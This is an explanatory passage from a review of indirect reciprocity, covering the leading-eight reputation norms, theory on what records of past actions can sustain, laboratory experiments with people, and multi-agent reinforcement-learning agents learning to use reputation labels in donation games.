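Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa made the search systematic in papers from 2004 and 2006. They also let the judgement depend on the donor's previous reputation. An assessment rule then assigns the donor one of two reputations in each of eight cases (two actions × two recipient reputations × two donor reputations), so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule specifies whether to help for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) gives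 the total as 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs.

The test for a pair's stability starts with a population in which everyone uses the pair and cooperates. A few mutants then adopt one of the other fifteen action rules, while everyone still judges them by the same assessment rule. The pair is stable if every kind of mutant earns less than the rest of the population. Eight pairs passed, and researchers call them the "leading eight". *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) notes that they reach full cooperation as errors become very rare.

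*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) sets out what they have in common. Five of the eight cases have a fixed answer, and the other three can go either way:

| Donor's action | Recipient | Donor before | Donor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good or bad | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Good or bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Good | Good |
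| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Either |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Either |
| Helps | Bad | Bad | Either |

The three open cases give 2³ = 8 assessment rules. The fixed cases make helping worthwhile, expose defectors, protect good agents that punish, and let bad agents regain a good reputation. Image scoring and shunning both fail on the third row, where a good donor refuses a bad recipient.

The action rules are nearly identical too. Good and bad donors both help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. A bad donor facing a bad recipient should help only if helping is the one way to regain a good reputation.

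Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight rules that ignore the donor's earlier reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses their usual labels, L3 and L6. If the donor's reputation makes no difference, the third row determines the fourth, and the only choice left is whether helping a bad recipient counts as good or bad.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's test starts from a population that already cooperates and already agrees on how to judge, so it shows which arrangements can last, but not whether a group will adopt one. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, and the reinforcement-learning agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained mostly ended up defecting, even under a good assessment rule.

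### What a record of actions alone can support

According to Wolitzky, biologists tend to compare a few strategies specified in advance, while economists look for all the equilibria that exist when agents may use any strategy. Economists can therefore ask whether some cleverer way of reading a first-order record, which contains an agent's own actions but nothing about the partners it met, could succeed where image scoring fails.

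The answer depends on two numbers, g and l, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The number g is, as before, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the gain from defecting against a defector. An agent that defects on a cooperator then gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l.

A first-order record shows the same entry, "defected", in both cases. Call the later cost of that entry P. For agents to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, two conditions must hold:

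- cooperating with a cooperator is better if P > g
- defecting on a defector is better if P < l
- so an agent strictly prefers to do both only if g < P < l

Such a P can exist only if g is less than l. If g is at least l, any penalty big enough to prevent cheating also prevents punishment.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove this for strict equilibria, in which every agent would do strictly worse by deviating. When g ≥ l, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium under any first-order record, however detailed. In a strict equilibrium, two agents with identical records must act alike. If they cooperate with each other, P exceeds g and therefore l, so they would also cooperate with a defector. If they defect on each other, P is below l and therefore g, so they would also defect on a cooperator. Every agent therefore treats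 all its partners the same way, whatever their records, so a bad record brings no penalty and everyone defects.

Heller and Mohlin reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, each agent sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's whole past, and a few agents are committed to fixed strategies that need not be in their interest. If g is larger than l, agents gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate, which are the ones with good records. Agents that cooperate at all would then save their defections for those partners, so an agent that always defected would receive at least as much cooperation as the others without ever cooperating itself. Heller and Mohlin conclude that universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives. The proof assumes that agents respond only to what they see of the current partner. Without that assumption, they can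 rule out full cooperation but not partial cooperation.

### The games on the boundary

In the donation game with simultaneous choices, the two gains are equal. Helping costs c whatever the partner does:

- against a helper, refusing yields b instead of b − c, a gain of c
- against a refuser, refusing yields 0 instead of −c, a gain of c

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0 has the same property. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both gains are 1, so g = l = 1. The most common games in research on reputation are therefore exactly on the boundary, where a first-order record supports no strict cooperative equilibrium.

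Cooperation is still possible there if agents are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Takahashi (2010) constructed such an equilibrium in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*. Celiktemur (2011) reports in lecture slides, *Micro Theory Reading Group*, that this works for any positive g and l, whereas Takahashi's strict cooperative equilibria need g < l.

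In the 2, 1, 3, 0 game with δ at 0.8, for example, every agent could cooperate with a partner that cooperated last time, and cooperate with probability 37.5% if the partner defected. An agent that defects gains 1 in that round, but its next partner is 62.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate. This lowers its expected payoff in the next round by 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, or exactly 1 after weighting by δ. The agent is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it is willing to follow the rule.

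Even a small change in δ would upset this balance unless the whole group adjusted the 37.5%. At 0.79, every agent would prefer to defect, and at 0.81, every agent would prefer to cooperate, even with defectors. Agents also have no reason to look at the record, since their payoff is the same however they use it. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, found that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, although letting agents talk can restore cooperation. For the boundary case, Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation can be an equilibrium but that only defection is evolutionarily stable.

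This affects how to read experiments that use these games. If agents with a first-order record fail to cooperate, the reason may be the payoffs, and the same record might work in another game. If they do cooperate, a strict preference for following the rule cannot explain it in a large group of calculating agents. They may be indifferent, or have some other reason to help, such as a habit from training. Comparing first-order records with richer ones is more informative, because the theory predicts a difference between them, provided that the agents use the extra information.

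Lowering the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −2 moves the game off the boundary. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is still 1, but the gain from defecting on a defector rises to 3, so a penalty of 2, for example, now deters cheating without deterring punishment. This makes cooperation easier to defend with a plain record. It also becomes harder to start, because the change doubles the share of cooperators an agent needs before it gains by joining them.

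Heller and Mohlin analyze this game with k = 2. Agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two. After seeing one, a sixth of the ordinary agents defect. If nobody reacted to a single defection, agents could defect occasionally with almost no risk that a partner would see two. But each defection would set off about two more if everybody reacted, and cooperation would collapse.

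The exact share comes from balancing the two sides. In their example, the committed agents choose at random, and an agent that sees a single defection should expect its partner to defect with probability 1/6:

- gain from defecting now: (1/6 × 3) + (5/6 × 1) = 4/3
- later cost: two future partners see the defection on average, a share q of them defect, and each of those costs the agent 4, so the total is 8q
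- the two are equal when q = 1/6

Agents who react to a single defection earn more than the others when they make up less than one sixth of the population, and less when they make up more. Their share therefore moves towards one sixth if successful strategies spread.

The two models differ on how far l must exceed g. In Heller and Mohlin's model, any excess is enough as long as agents see at least two actions. Clark and colleagues assume that records contain errors, and require strict equilibria in which partners do not miss an outcome that both would prefer. Under these conditions, cooperation needs either g < 1 or l > g + g². When g is 1, l must be above 2, so the lone cooperator's payoff must be below −1. If that payoff is −0.5, cooperation can last in Heller and Mohlin's model but not in Clark and colleagues' model.

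Universal defection remains an equilibrium in Heller and Mohlin's model whatever agents observe. But they also report that cooperation is the only stable outcome when g < l, agents see at least two past actions, and agents can exchange messages before they play that slightly reduce the sender's payoff. Under these conditions, a few newcomers to a population of defectors can send a message that nobody else sends, cooperate with whoever sends it back, and defect otherwise. The newcomers outperform the defectors, so universal defection isn't stable. When g > l, the same messages leave no stable outcome, and the population occasionally switches between cooperation and defection.

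### Adding context to the record

Clark and colleagues show that adding a little context to the records removes the obstacle. Their "second-order" records also include what each partner did in the same encounter, whereas biologists use the term for rules that consult the recipient's reputation. Defection can then count as an offence only when the partner cooperated. With long-lived agents and rare errors, this is enough to support nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the two on the boundary. Clark and colleagues compare eBay, where users cannot see how a partner's earlier partners behaved, with Airbnb, where they can look up the feedback those earlier partners received.

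Heller and Mohlin are less optimistic about the same information when agents see only a few encounters from a partner's past. In their model, cooperation then requires g < (l + 1)/2, which means b > 2c in the donation game. The 2, 1, 3, 0 dilemma is equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, so it lies exactly on this boundary too. A test with a larger benefit would be easier to interpret.

Hiding some information can make cooperation easier to sustain. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents see how a partner treated cooperators but not how it treated defectors. Punishing a defector therefore doesn't hurt an agent's record, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma.

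Another solution, from Clark and colleagues, is to change the game by adding the option of walking away, which gives both agents less than mutual cooperation does. No agent wants to walk away from a cooperator, so exits can be treated as harmless, and a first-order record that counts only defections is enough. They connect this to a dispute over whether people punish cheats because of social preferences or mostly just avoid them.

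Rules based on standing need more information than any of these. To judge whether X was right to refuse Y, an observer must know Y's standing, which depends on the standing of the agents that Y refused, and so on back through the group's history. An observer may have to reconstruct this chain unless each agent has an up-to-date public label. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky criticize both older approaches, image scoring for its weak incentives and standing for its reliance on information.

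A record also has to be complete. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that if agents can erase entries from their own records, no strict equilibrium supports any cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma.

### When agents judge for themselves

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that a central authority watches everyone and gives each agent one reputation that all others accept. If agents judge for themselves instead, they can disagree about whether X is good. Christian Hilbe and co-authors extended the theory to private and noisy judgements in 2018. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* summarizes this line of work as finding that the leading eight become less effective, because one mistaken judgement affects how agents interpret later encounters.

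Suppose V and W watch the same encounters. X helps someone, but W mistakenly sees a refusal, so V thinks X is good and W thinks X is bad. Y then has to choose whether to help X. Under stern judging, V and W will disagree about Y whatever Y does. If Y helps, V approves because X is good, and W disapproves because X is bad. If Y refuses, their judgements are reversed. The disagreement will then spread to the next agent who chooses whether to help Y.

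A small calculation shows where this leads. Let each observer misread 1% of actions. In about 2% of encounters exactly one of the two is mistaken. Call this share f, and let d be the share of agents about whom V and W disagree. After everyone has acted once more as a donor:

- new d = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f
- d stops changing only when it reaches 1/2

V and W start in full agreement, but they disagree on about a quarter of the agents after 17 rounds of judgement and on about 43% after 50. Eventually their opinions match no more often than coin tosses would, and making errors rarer only delays this.

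Disagreement spreads less under simple standing. Both observers approve of Y if Y helps X, so their disagreement about X spreads only if Y refuses. If half of all donors would refuse a recipient whose reputation is in dispute, d settles at about 4%. Under image scoring it stays at 2%, because X's reputation plays no part in judging Y. Image scoring, which has the weakest incentives, is therefore the least vulnerable to private disagreement.

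*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces good and bad with a continuous scale and compares how quickly the leading eight recover from a single disagreement. The key factor is again how observers judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a case that simple standing and stern judging treat differently.

The most direct of several remedies researchers have considered is a shared institution that issues one label per agent, which brings back the central authority that Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed. The institution can still make mistakes, but everyone acts on the same mistake, and under the leading eight an agent wrongly labeled bad can regain a good label by helping a good recipient.

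Gossip is a more decentralised solution. If W adopts V's opinion of an agent after 10% of judgements in the calculation above, disagreement under stern judging levels off at about 13% instead of 50%. If W does so after half of judgements, it falls to about 2%. Honest gossip can therefore remove much of the disagreement that an institution would, but only if agents exchange opinions often relative to how often they misread one another.

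More tolerant rules are a third option. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* studies agents that are generous in how they act, such as by sometimes helping a recipient they think is bad, or in how they judge, such as by sometimes approving of an act that their rule condemns. Generosity limits the damage from a mistaken bad opinion, but it also weakens the penalty for cheating. In the donation game with alternating roles, c = 1 and b = 2, if agents overlook one unjustified refusal in ten, the lowest δ at which helping is worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56.

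Recent theory builds such tolerance into the rule itself. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, an act earns a good reputation with some probability, and in some cases this randomness makes cooperation more stable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) derives stability conditions for rules of this kind, allowing for mistakes in acting, perceiving and judging. Because there are infinitely many such rules, researchers can no longer check them one by one as Ohtsuki and Iwasa did. Lin and colleagues have recipients send signals about their donors, and ask whether a single learning agent can find its best reply to a population that already follows simple standing or stern judging. This leaves open how a population would come to share such a rule.

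## Experiments with people, 1990 to 2018

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether groups reach the cooperative outcomes that theory allows. The volunteers, mostly students, play for small sums of real money and don't know who their partners are. After each round a computer randomly decides whether the game continues, so the experimenter controls δ. Most experiments run several such games in a session, which gives people time to learn.

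### The risk of cooperating alone

In a fixed pair, each player already knows everything the partner has done in the game, so pairs show how people behave when missing information is not the obstacle. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies of prisoner's dilemmas in fixed pairs, including some with a single round, which gave them 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. The share who cooperated in the first round of a game was:

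| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

People learned not to cooperate where cooperation could not last. Where it could last, only about half of them cooperated, even after many games.

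A shared future increases cooperation much more once people have experience with repeated games. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had each participant play one repeated game per condition against a programmed opponent. Cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as the probability of another round (δ) went from about 0.1 to 0.9. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply a rise of about 13 percentage points in people's first game but 61 points in their fifteenth. An experiment that stops after one game can therefore miss most of the effect.

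The threshold from the two-strategy game, which is the share of conditional cooperators an agent needs before cooperating pays, explains much of the remaining variation. It was (1 − δ)/δ for the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. For other prisoner's dilemmas, rescale the payoffs to g and l as before and compare the two strategies, with all totals multiplied by (1 − δ):

- with a conditional cooperator, cooperating earns 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g) more than defecting
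- with a defector, it earns (1 − δ)l less
- the two balance when p = (1 − δ)l / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)]

In one experiment, with δ = 0.875 and g = l = 1/3, this threshold is about 5%, and 86% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In another, with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and l = 8, the threshold is 80%. Hardly anyone cooperated in that round, even though cooperation is an equilibrium in both experiments.

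When the threshold was above 50%, people cooperated about as rarely as in games with a single round. Below 50%, a threshold 10 points lower went with roughly 11 points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. So people respond to the risk of being the only cooperator.

### Strangers who see one step back

Duffy and Ochs took away the fixed partner. They used the 2, 0, 3, 1 dilemma with every payoff multiplied by ten, so that mutual cooperation earned each player 20 cents, and set δ at 0.9. In their main sessions, each of 14 people met a new, anonymous partner every round. Some groups learned nothing about the partner. Others saw either the partner's last action or the average payoff in the partner's last encounter, which reveals whether neither, one or both of the players in it defected. For comparison, further groups of 14 played in fixed pairs. They cooperated at these rates:

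| What people knew about their partner | First half of session | Second half | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Average payoff in the partner's last encounter | 18.6% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| The partner's last action | 19.8% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Same partner throughout the game | 46.2% | 63.4% | 54.9% |

In the very first round, between 43% and 52% cooperated in all four conditions. The gap opened as people learned what their situation allowed.

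With these payoffs, the threat of contagion could in theory sustain full cooperation in any group of up to 30, so the strangers could have reached a cooperative equilibrium but did not. Groups of six with no information cooperated 14.9% of the time, a rate not significantly different from that of the groups of 14.

Information about the past more than doubled the rate, which was very low without it. The increase was statistically significant for payoff information but not for information about the last action. However, participants saw the last action in only three sessions, with rates ranging from 9% to 28%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It showed that neither kind of information came close to matching the effect of a fixed partner.

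Before a single-round game, Duffy and Ochs asked another 42 people how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before they would too. A third said they never would. The other 28 gave a number, which averaged eight. All 42 then played the repeated game with strangers and no information, and cooperated in 4% of rounds. Most of them were apparently willing to cooperate in a group where most others did, but they were not in such a group and nobody could create one alone.

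Cooperation jumped at the start of each new game and then fell, largely because some participants cooperated in the first round and gave up when others did not reciprocate. Fewer participants cooperated in the first round as a session went on.

Duffy and Ochs also changed how players were paired halfway through some sessions. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped cooperating almost at once when the computer began to shuffle partners, and groups that had learned to defect with shuffled partners began cooperating as soon as they got fixed ones.

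### Records with and without identities

The clearest evidence that a visible history can help comes from a 2009 experiment by Camera and Casari. They put people into groups of four, paired them at random each round, and set δ to 0.95. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. Each of the 160 participants played five games and never shared a group with the same person twice.

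The experiment had four conditions. In the first, people saw only their own encounters. In the second, they also saw everyone's actions, but in random order and without identities. In the third, they saw the full history with ID numbers, so they could look up what their current partner had done to them and to others. In the fourth, there was no public record, but each player could give up 5 points to deduct 10 from their partner.

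| Condition | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own encounters only | 73.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Everyone's actions, no identities | 70.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Everyone's actions, with ID numbers | 87.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Own encounters, with paid punishment | 84.5% | 74.2% | 65.2% |

The anonymous record had no measurable effect on cooperation. The record with ID numbers raised cooperation by 22 points, and in more than a third of the groups with ID numbers, people cooperated over 98% of the time. Each condition had only two sessions, and the tests treat groups that shared members at different times as independent. The statistics therefore warrant some caution, but the gap is large.

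How did the ID numbers help? Someone who sees a defection in such a group can respond in at least three ways, each of which could sustain full cooperation if everyone adopted it:

- defect on everybody after any defection in the group, which works if δ is at least 0.25
- defect on everybody, but only after being cheated personally, which needs δ ≥ 0.44
- defect only on the person who did the cheating, which needs δ ≥ 0.5

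The first threat is the strongest, but people rarely used it. With ID numbers, they mostly chose the third and weakest. After being cheated, a typical participant was about 36 percentage points less likely to cooperate with that partner later. A defection against somebody else lowered cooperation by about 12 points, and Camera and Casari say people largely ignored such defections.

People used the record mainly to recognise who had cheated them, which is direct reciprocity. They made little use of its information about third parties, so it did not work as a reputation in the usual sense. The experiment cannot fully separate these two uses, because it had no condition in which people saw ID numbers but not the histories of others. First-round cooperation was also higher with ID numbers, before there was any history to read, which suggests that some people cooperated more because they expected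 others to recognise them.

The punishment condition supports the same conclusion. Players learned nothing about anyone's past, but they could punish a defector without hurting the rest of the group. Cooperators who met a defector paid to punish in 58% of cases, although no purely self-interested player would. Those who punished cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not. Being able to punish the defector seems to have kept them from retaliating against their next partner. The fines destroyed part of the gain from cooperation, so the net gain was smaller than in the condition with ID numbers, despite a similar rate of cooperation.

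In every condition, people also became less willing to cooperate after a defection, and their willingness did not recover. Everyone in a session saw the random number that decided whether the game continued. A group could have used it to agree on when to start cooperating again, as in Ellison's solution to contagion, but there is no sign that any did.

### Records that people have to pay for

*Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018) studied records that cost something to make or to read. The experiment again used groups of four, paired at random, with δ = 0.93. A coin toss made one member of each pair the seller and the other the buyer. If the seller kept a good, both got 8 points. If the seller handed it over, the seller got 2 and the buyer got 20. This is a donation game in which the donor gives up 6 points so that the recipient gains 12. Full cooperation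 is an equilibrium with or without a record.

Two versions added an anonymous record of what a person had done as a seller over at most the last six rounds. In the first, a buyer could pay 1 point to record the seller's action, and later sellers could read the record for free. In the second, every seller's action was recorded automatically, but a seller had to pay 1 point to see the buyer's record.

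| | No record | Buyers pay to report | Sellers pay to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 48.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| How often people paid | – | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Net gain per group and round, out of 12 points | 5.78 | 4.01 | 5.69 |

Neither record raised cooperation, and cooperation was significantly lower with the one that depended on reports. The fees were too small to explain the loss, at about half a point per round in the reporting version and a quarter of a point in the other.

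The reporting version failed partly because people paid to record 33% of helpful acts but only 16% of refusals. This was close to the reverse of what the group needed, since reports of refusals alone would have been enough to identify free riders, and would have cost less if most people cooperated. If one refusal in six is recorded and a person is the seller half the time, somebody who never helps would still have no refusals on record about 60% of the time. Reporting is itself a small public good, because the reporter pays and whoever meets the seller next benefits.

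In the other version the information was there, but people rarely looked. Sellers who did look were about 42 percentage points more likely to help a buyer who had mostly helped others. That sounds like a strong incentive to build a good record, until one multiplies it out. Suppose that one act of help is enough to give a person a good record for the next six rounds:

- the person will be the buyer in about three of those rounds
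- the seller looks 12.1% of the time, and is then 41.5 points more likely to help
- help is worth 12 points, so the expected benefit is 3 × 0.121 × 0.415 × 12, or about 1.8 points

Helping cost 6. On these rough figures, a good record returned less than a third of what it cost to earn, even under a generous assumption about how much one act can do. The record shifted some earnings from frequent defectors to frequent cooperators, but not enough to make cooperation the better choice.

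### Why the same idea worked in one experiment and not in others

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Duffy and Ochs | Camera and Casari, 2009 | Camera and Casari, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| δ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator (g) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected later meetings with the same partner | 0.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Record | Partner's last action | All actions, with ID numbers | Up to six rounds, anonymous, for a fee |
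| Cooperation without the record | 7.5% | 59.5% | 48.2% |
| Cooperation with it | 17.3% | 81.5% | 37.5% or 49.4% |

The row on later meetings seems to me the most informative. At δ = 0.9 a game lasts nine more rounds on average, and in a group of 14 the chance of drawing a particular partner in any round is 1 in 13, so two players can expect to meet again 9/13, or about 0.7, times. Cheating that partner gains 10 cents now and loses 10 cents at each later meeting if the partner retaliates. The expected loss is about 7 cents, so cheating pays. Even if Duffy and Ochs had added ID numbers, personal retaliation could not have sustained cooperation in their groups of 14, and people would have had to punish partners for cheating others.

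In the 2009 experiment, cheating gained 5 points and put 15 points at risk at each of about six later meetings. Personal retaliation was easily enough to deter cheating, and people relied on it. By the calculation above, adjusted for the longer gaps between meetings, someone who planned to retaliate personally would earn more by cooperating than by cheating as long as about 5% of the others planned to do the same.

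The 2018 records provided nearly the opposite of the information that had worked before. They showed how a partner had treated others, which participants in 2009 had mostly ignored, but not the partner's identity, which would have let participants recognise a cheat. Participants also had to pay to use the records. Camera and Casari mention this fee as a possible reason for the failure, along with uneven use and the ambiguity of a recorded refusal.

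Another possible explanation is that the successful record contained more information. All three games have g = l, the boundary case in which a first-order record supports no strict cooperative equilibrium in a large group. The records that failed were first-order, while the one that succeeded also showed who had met whom, so a reader could work out whether a defection had been retaliation. These results fit the theory, but the theory attributes success to people using that extra information, and for the most part they didn't. I put more weight on the repeated meetings, although only an experiment that varied one feature at a time could settle the question.

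Group size also matters. When Camera and Casari ran their 2009 game without a record in groups of 14, cooperation was 23.6%, compared with 59.5% in groups of four, though the larger groups played only one game and so had less time to learn.

Other experiments with free records had mixed results. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2005) had one member of each random pair choose between giving the other a large sum and keeping a small one. Duffy and Ochs report that people gave much more when later partners would see a score based on past behaviour, at least when giving was expensive. This is more than standard theory allows in a game with a fixed number of rounds. In an experiment by Steven Schwartz and colleagues (2000), disclosure of past behaviour strongly affected cooperation at first, but cooperation declined with experience under each form of disclosure. Dale Stahl tested a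 colour-coded record in an open-ended game, and Camera and Casari describe it as not always effective. A free record can help strangers, but early results may overstate the benefit.

### What people read into a past

People seem either to find it hard to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones or to think it isn't worth the effort. In 2001, Manfred Milinski and co-authors planted a player who never helped anybody in groups playing a giving game, and observed how people treated those who refused to help this player. Their behaviour was closer to image scoring than to a standing rule, which is hard to explain because image scoring gives people little reason to punish.

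The 2018 experiment suggests a partial solution to the problem. Where buyers could pay to report, sellers were 16 points more likely to help someone with at least one helpful act on record, and 10 points less likely to help someone with at least one refusal. Where sellers paid to see the record, a mostly helpful one raised the chance of help by 42 points, while a mostly unhelpful one had no detectable effect. In both versions, a good record affected people's decisions more than a bad one. They may have understood that a refusal, unlike a helpful act, is ambiguous. Or they may have already expected strangers to be unhelpful, in which case a bad record told them little.

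### When a group's own history holds it back

Dal Bó and Fréchette, citing 1990 work by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, note that people do not reliably reach the best equilibrium in coordination games either. A shared history might be expected to help most in these games, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, so punishment is irrelevant and only the players' expectations matter.

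Van Huyck and his co-authors had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone's payoff rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with their own:

- payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number) − $0.10 × (own number)
- if everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30
- if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70
- someone who chooses 7 when the lowest number is 1 gets $0.10

Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so this is a stag hunt with seven levels. After each round, people learned the group's lowest number. In all the large groups, that number fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there, while most fixed pairs gradually reached 7.

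The same arithmetic explains the difference between pairs and large groups. If players consider only 7 and 1, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 when everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less when anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that everyone else will choose it is above 50%. A player in a pair needs to be just over 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen, because 0.95 to the 14th power is roughly 0.5. One cautious member is enough to lower the group's minimum, and everyone then sees their fears confirmed in the public history.

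John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2002) compared two sources of information in simple two-person games: a partner's previous action and a non-binding message about what the partner was about to do. Both helped, and which helped more depended on the game. In a stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is fairly believable, since someone who expects the other player to hunt stag wants to do so too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player loses nothing by breaking a promise to cooperate. Even so, Camera and Casari cite a repeated-dilemma experiment in which a chat box raised cooperation in groups of four by 40 percentage points, about twice the effect of revealing ID numbers. Conversation lets people agree to change what the group is doing, which they can't do with only a record of its past actions.

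Roberto Weber (2006) used shared history to help large groups coordinate. He played a similar lowest-number game, but started with two people, who coordinate easily, and slowly added members until there were twelve. Groups that started at full size fell to the lowest choice, as in 1990. Some of the groups that grew slowly were still coordinating on high numbers at twelve members, but only if newcomers had watched the earlier rounds. The same kind of public history that kept Van Huyck's groups at 1 helped these groups keep choosing high numbers, because they had already coordinated well by the time they were large enough for trust to be difficult.

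## Reinforcement-learning agents with reputations, 2021 to 2026

Unlike people in a laboratory experiment, a reinforcement-learning agent starts training without knowing what a bad reputation is. A reputation is just another number among its inputs, and its actions are random at first. The agents in a group have to learn what the number means while they are still learning how to act on it. Since 2021, computer scientists have tested whether groups can do this. Without further help, the agents often end up defecting, even under a rule that could support cooperation.

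### Why a good reputation earns nothing at first

Consider the donation game with simultaneous choices under stern judging, the rule that approves of helping good partners and refusing bad ones. An agent gets a new label after every encounter, so each label affects only the next round. Let h₁ be the chance that the next partner helps an agent labelled good, and h₀ the chance that it helps one labelled bad. An agent that meets a good partner has two options:

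- help: lose c now, and expect δh₁b in the next round
- refuse: lose nothing now, and expect δh₀b in the next round
- so helping pays if δ(h₁ − h₀)b > c

Agents that act at random help good and bad partners equally often, so h₁ equals h₀ and helping earns nothing in return. Each agent therefore learns to refuse, which is correct at that stage. Once most agents refuse everybody, h₁ and h₀ are both close to zero, so they cannot differ by much. The labels also stop carrying information. Under stern judging, an agent that always refuses becomes good after meeting a bad partner and bad after meeting a good one, so about half of such a group has a good label at any time.

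Even when some partners respond to an agent's label, the agent has difficulty learning the label's value because the reward for helping is delayed. The reward comes a round later, from a different partner, when the agent may be taking a different action. A Q-learning agent can reliably connect the reward to the earlier help only if it keeps separate estimates for rounds in which its own label is good and rounds in which it is bad.

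### Ten learners under a good rule

Anastassacos and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents in this game. A central observer applied stern judging and made a mistake about once in a thousand judgements. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters, and agents took a random action 10% of the time. The discount factor, which corresponds to δ, was 0.99. The cost c was 1, and the experimenters did 20 runs for each value of b.

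At b = 5, the agents cooperated barely more under stern judging than under a rule that labels everyone bad. At b = 10, they sustained about 40% cooperation. An evolutionary model, in which agents copy others that do well, predicts 70% to 75% cooperation for ten agents at b = 5. The paper reports averages over the 20 runs, not the number of runs that reached cooperation, so the 40% could mean full cooperation in eight runs and none in the other twelve, or partial cooperation in all of them.

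The condition above suggests why b = 10 was easier. At b = 10, the gap between h₁ and h₀ has to exceed about 10%, so it is enough if one of an agent's nine possible partners happens to help only good partners. At b = 5, the gap has to exceed 20%, so two of the nine have to behave this way at the same time.

It is unclear whether the learners' tables of estimates included their own reputations. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the learner's situation as its partner's reputation alone, in which case the table could not record the value of the learner's own label. However, their action rules use both reputations, so the tables may have too. If they did not, the failure would reflect the limits of what these agents could represent more than the effects of reputation.

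The paper mainly argues that reputation replaces one problem with two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on how to act on labels and, without a central observer, on how to assign them. The first is harder than it looks because the two labels are interchangeable under stern judging. If every agent helps partners labelled 0 and refuses those labelled 1, the reverse of the usual reading, then an agent gets a 0 for helping a 0 or refusing a 1. Soon everyone has a 0 and helps everyone else. This works as well as the usual convention, as long as the whole group uses it.

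### Seeded agents and an added reward

The first remedy was to seed the group with fixed agents that help partners labelled good and refuse the rest. At b = 5, cooperation rose abruptly once seeds made up 20% of the group. This matches the threshold from the condition, since 22% of a learner's possible partners respond to its label when two of ten agents are seeds, but only 11% do when there is one seed. Anastassacos and colleagues found that groups of other sizes needed the same proportion of seeds. The learners adopted the seeds' rule, and the reversed reading of the labels disappeared. Seeds therefore solve both parts of the problem, because they make a good label valuable from the start and fix which label is the good one.

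The second remedy, "introspection", adds a reward for what an agent's behaviour would earn against a copy of itself. Let w be the weight on this imagined payoff. Helping a copy yields b − c and refusing it yields 0, so helping changes the agent's total reward for the round by:

- (1 − w)(−c) + w(b − c) = wb − c
- this is positive when w > c/b

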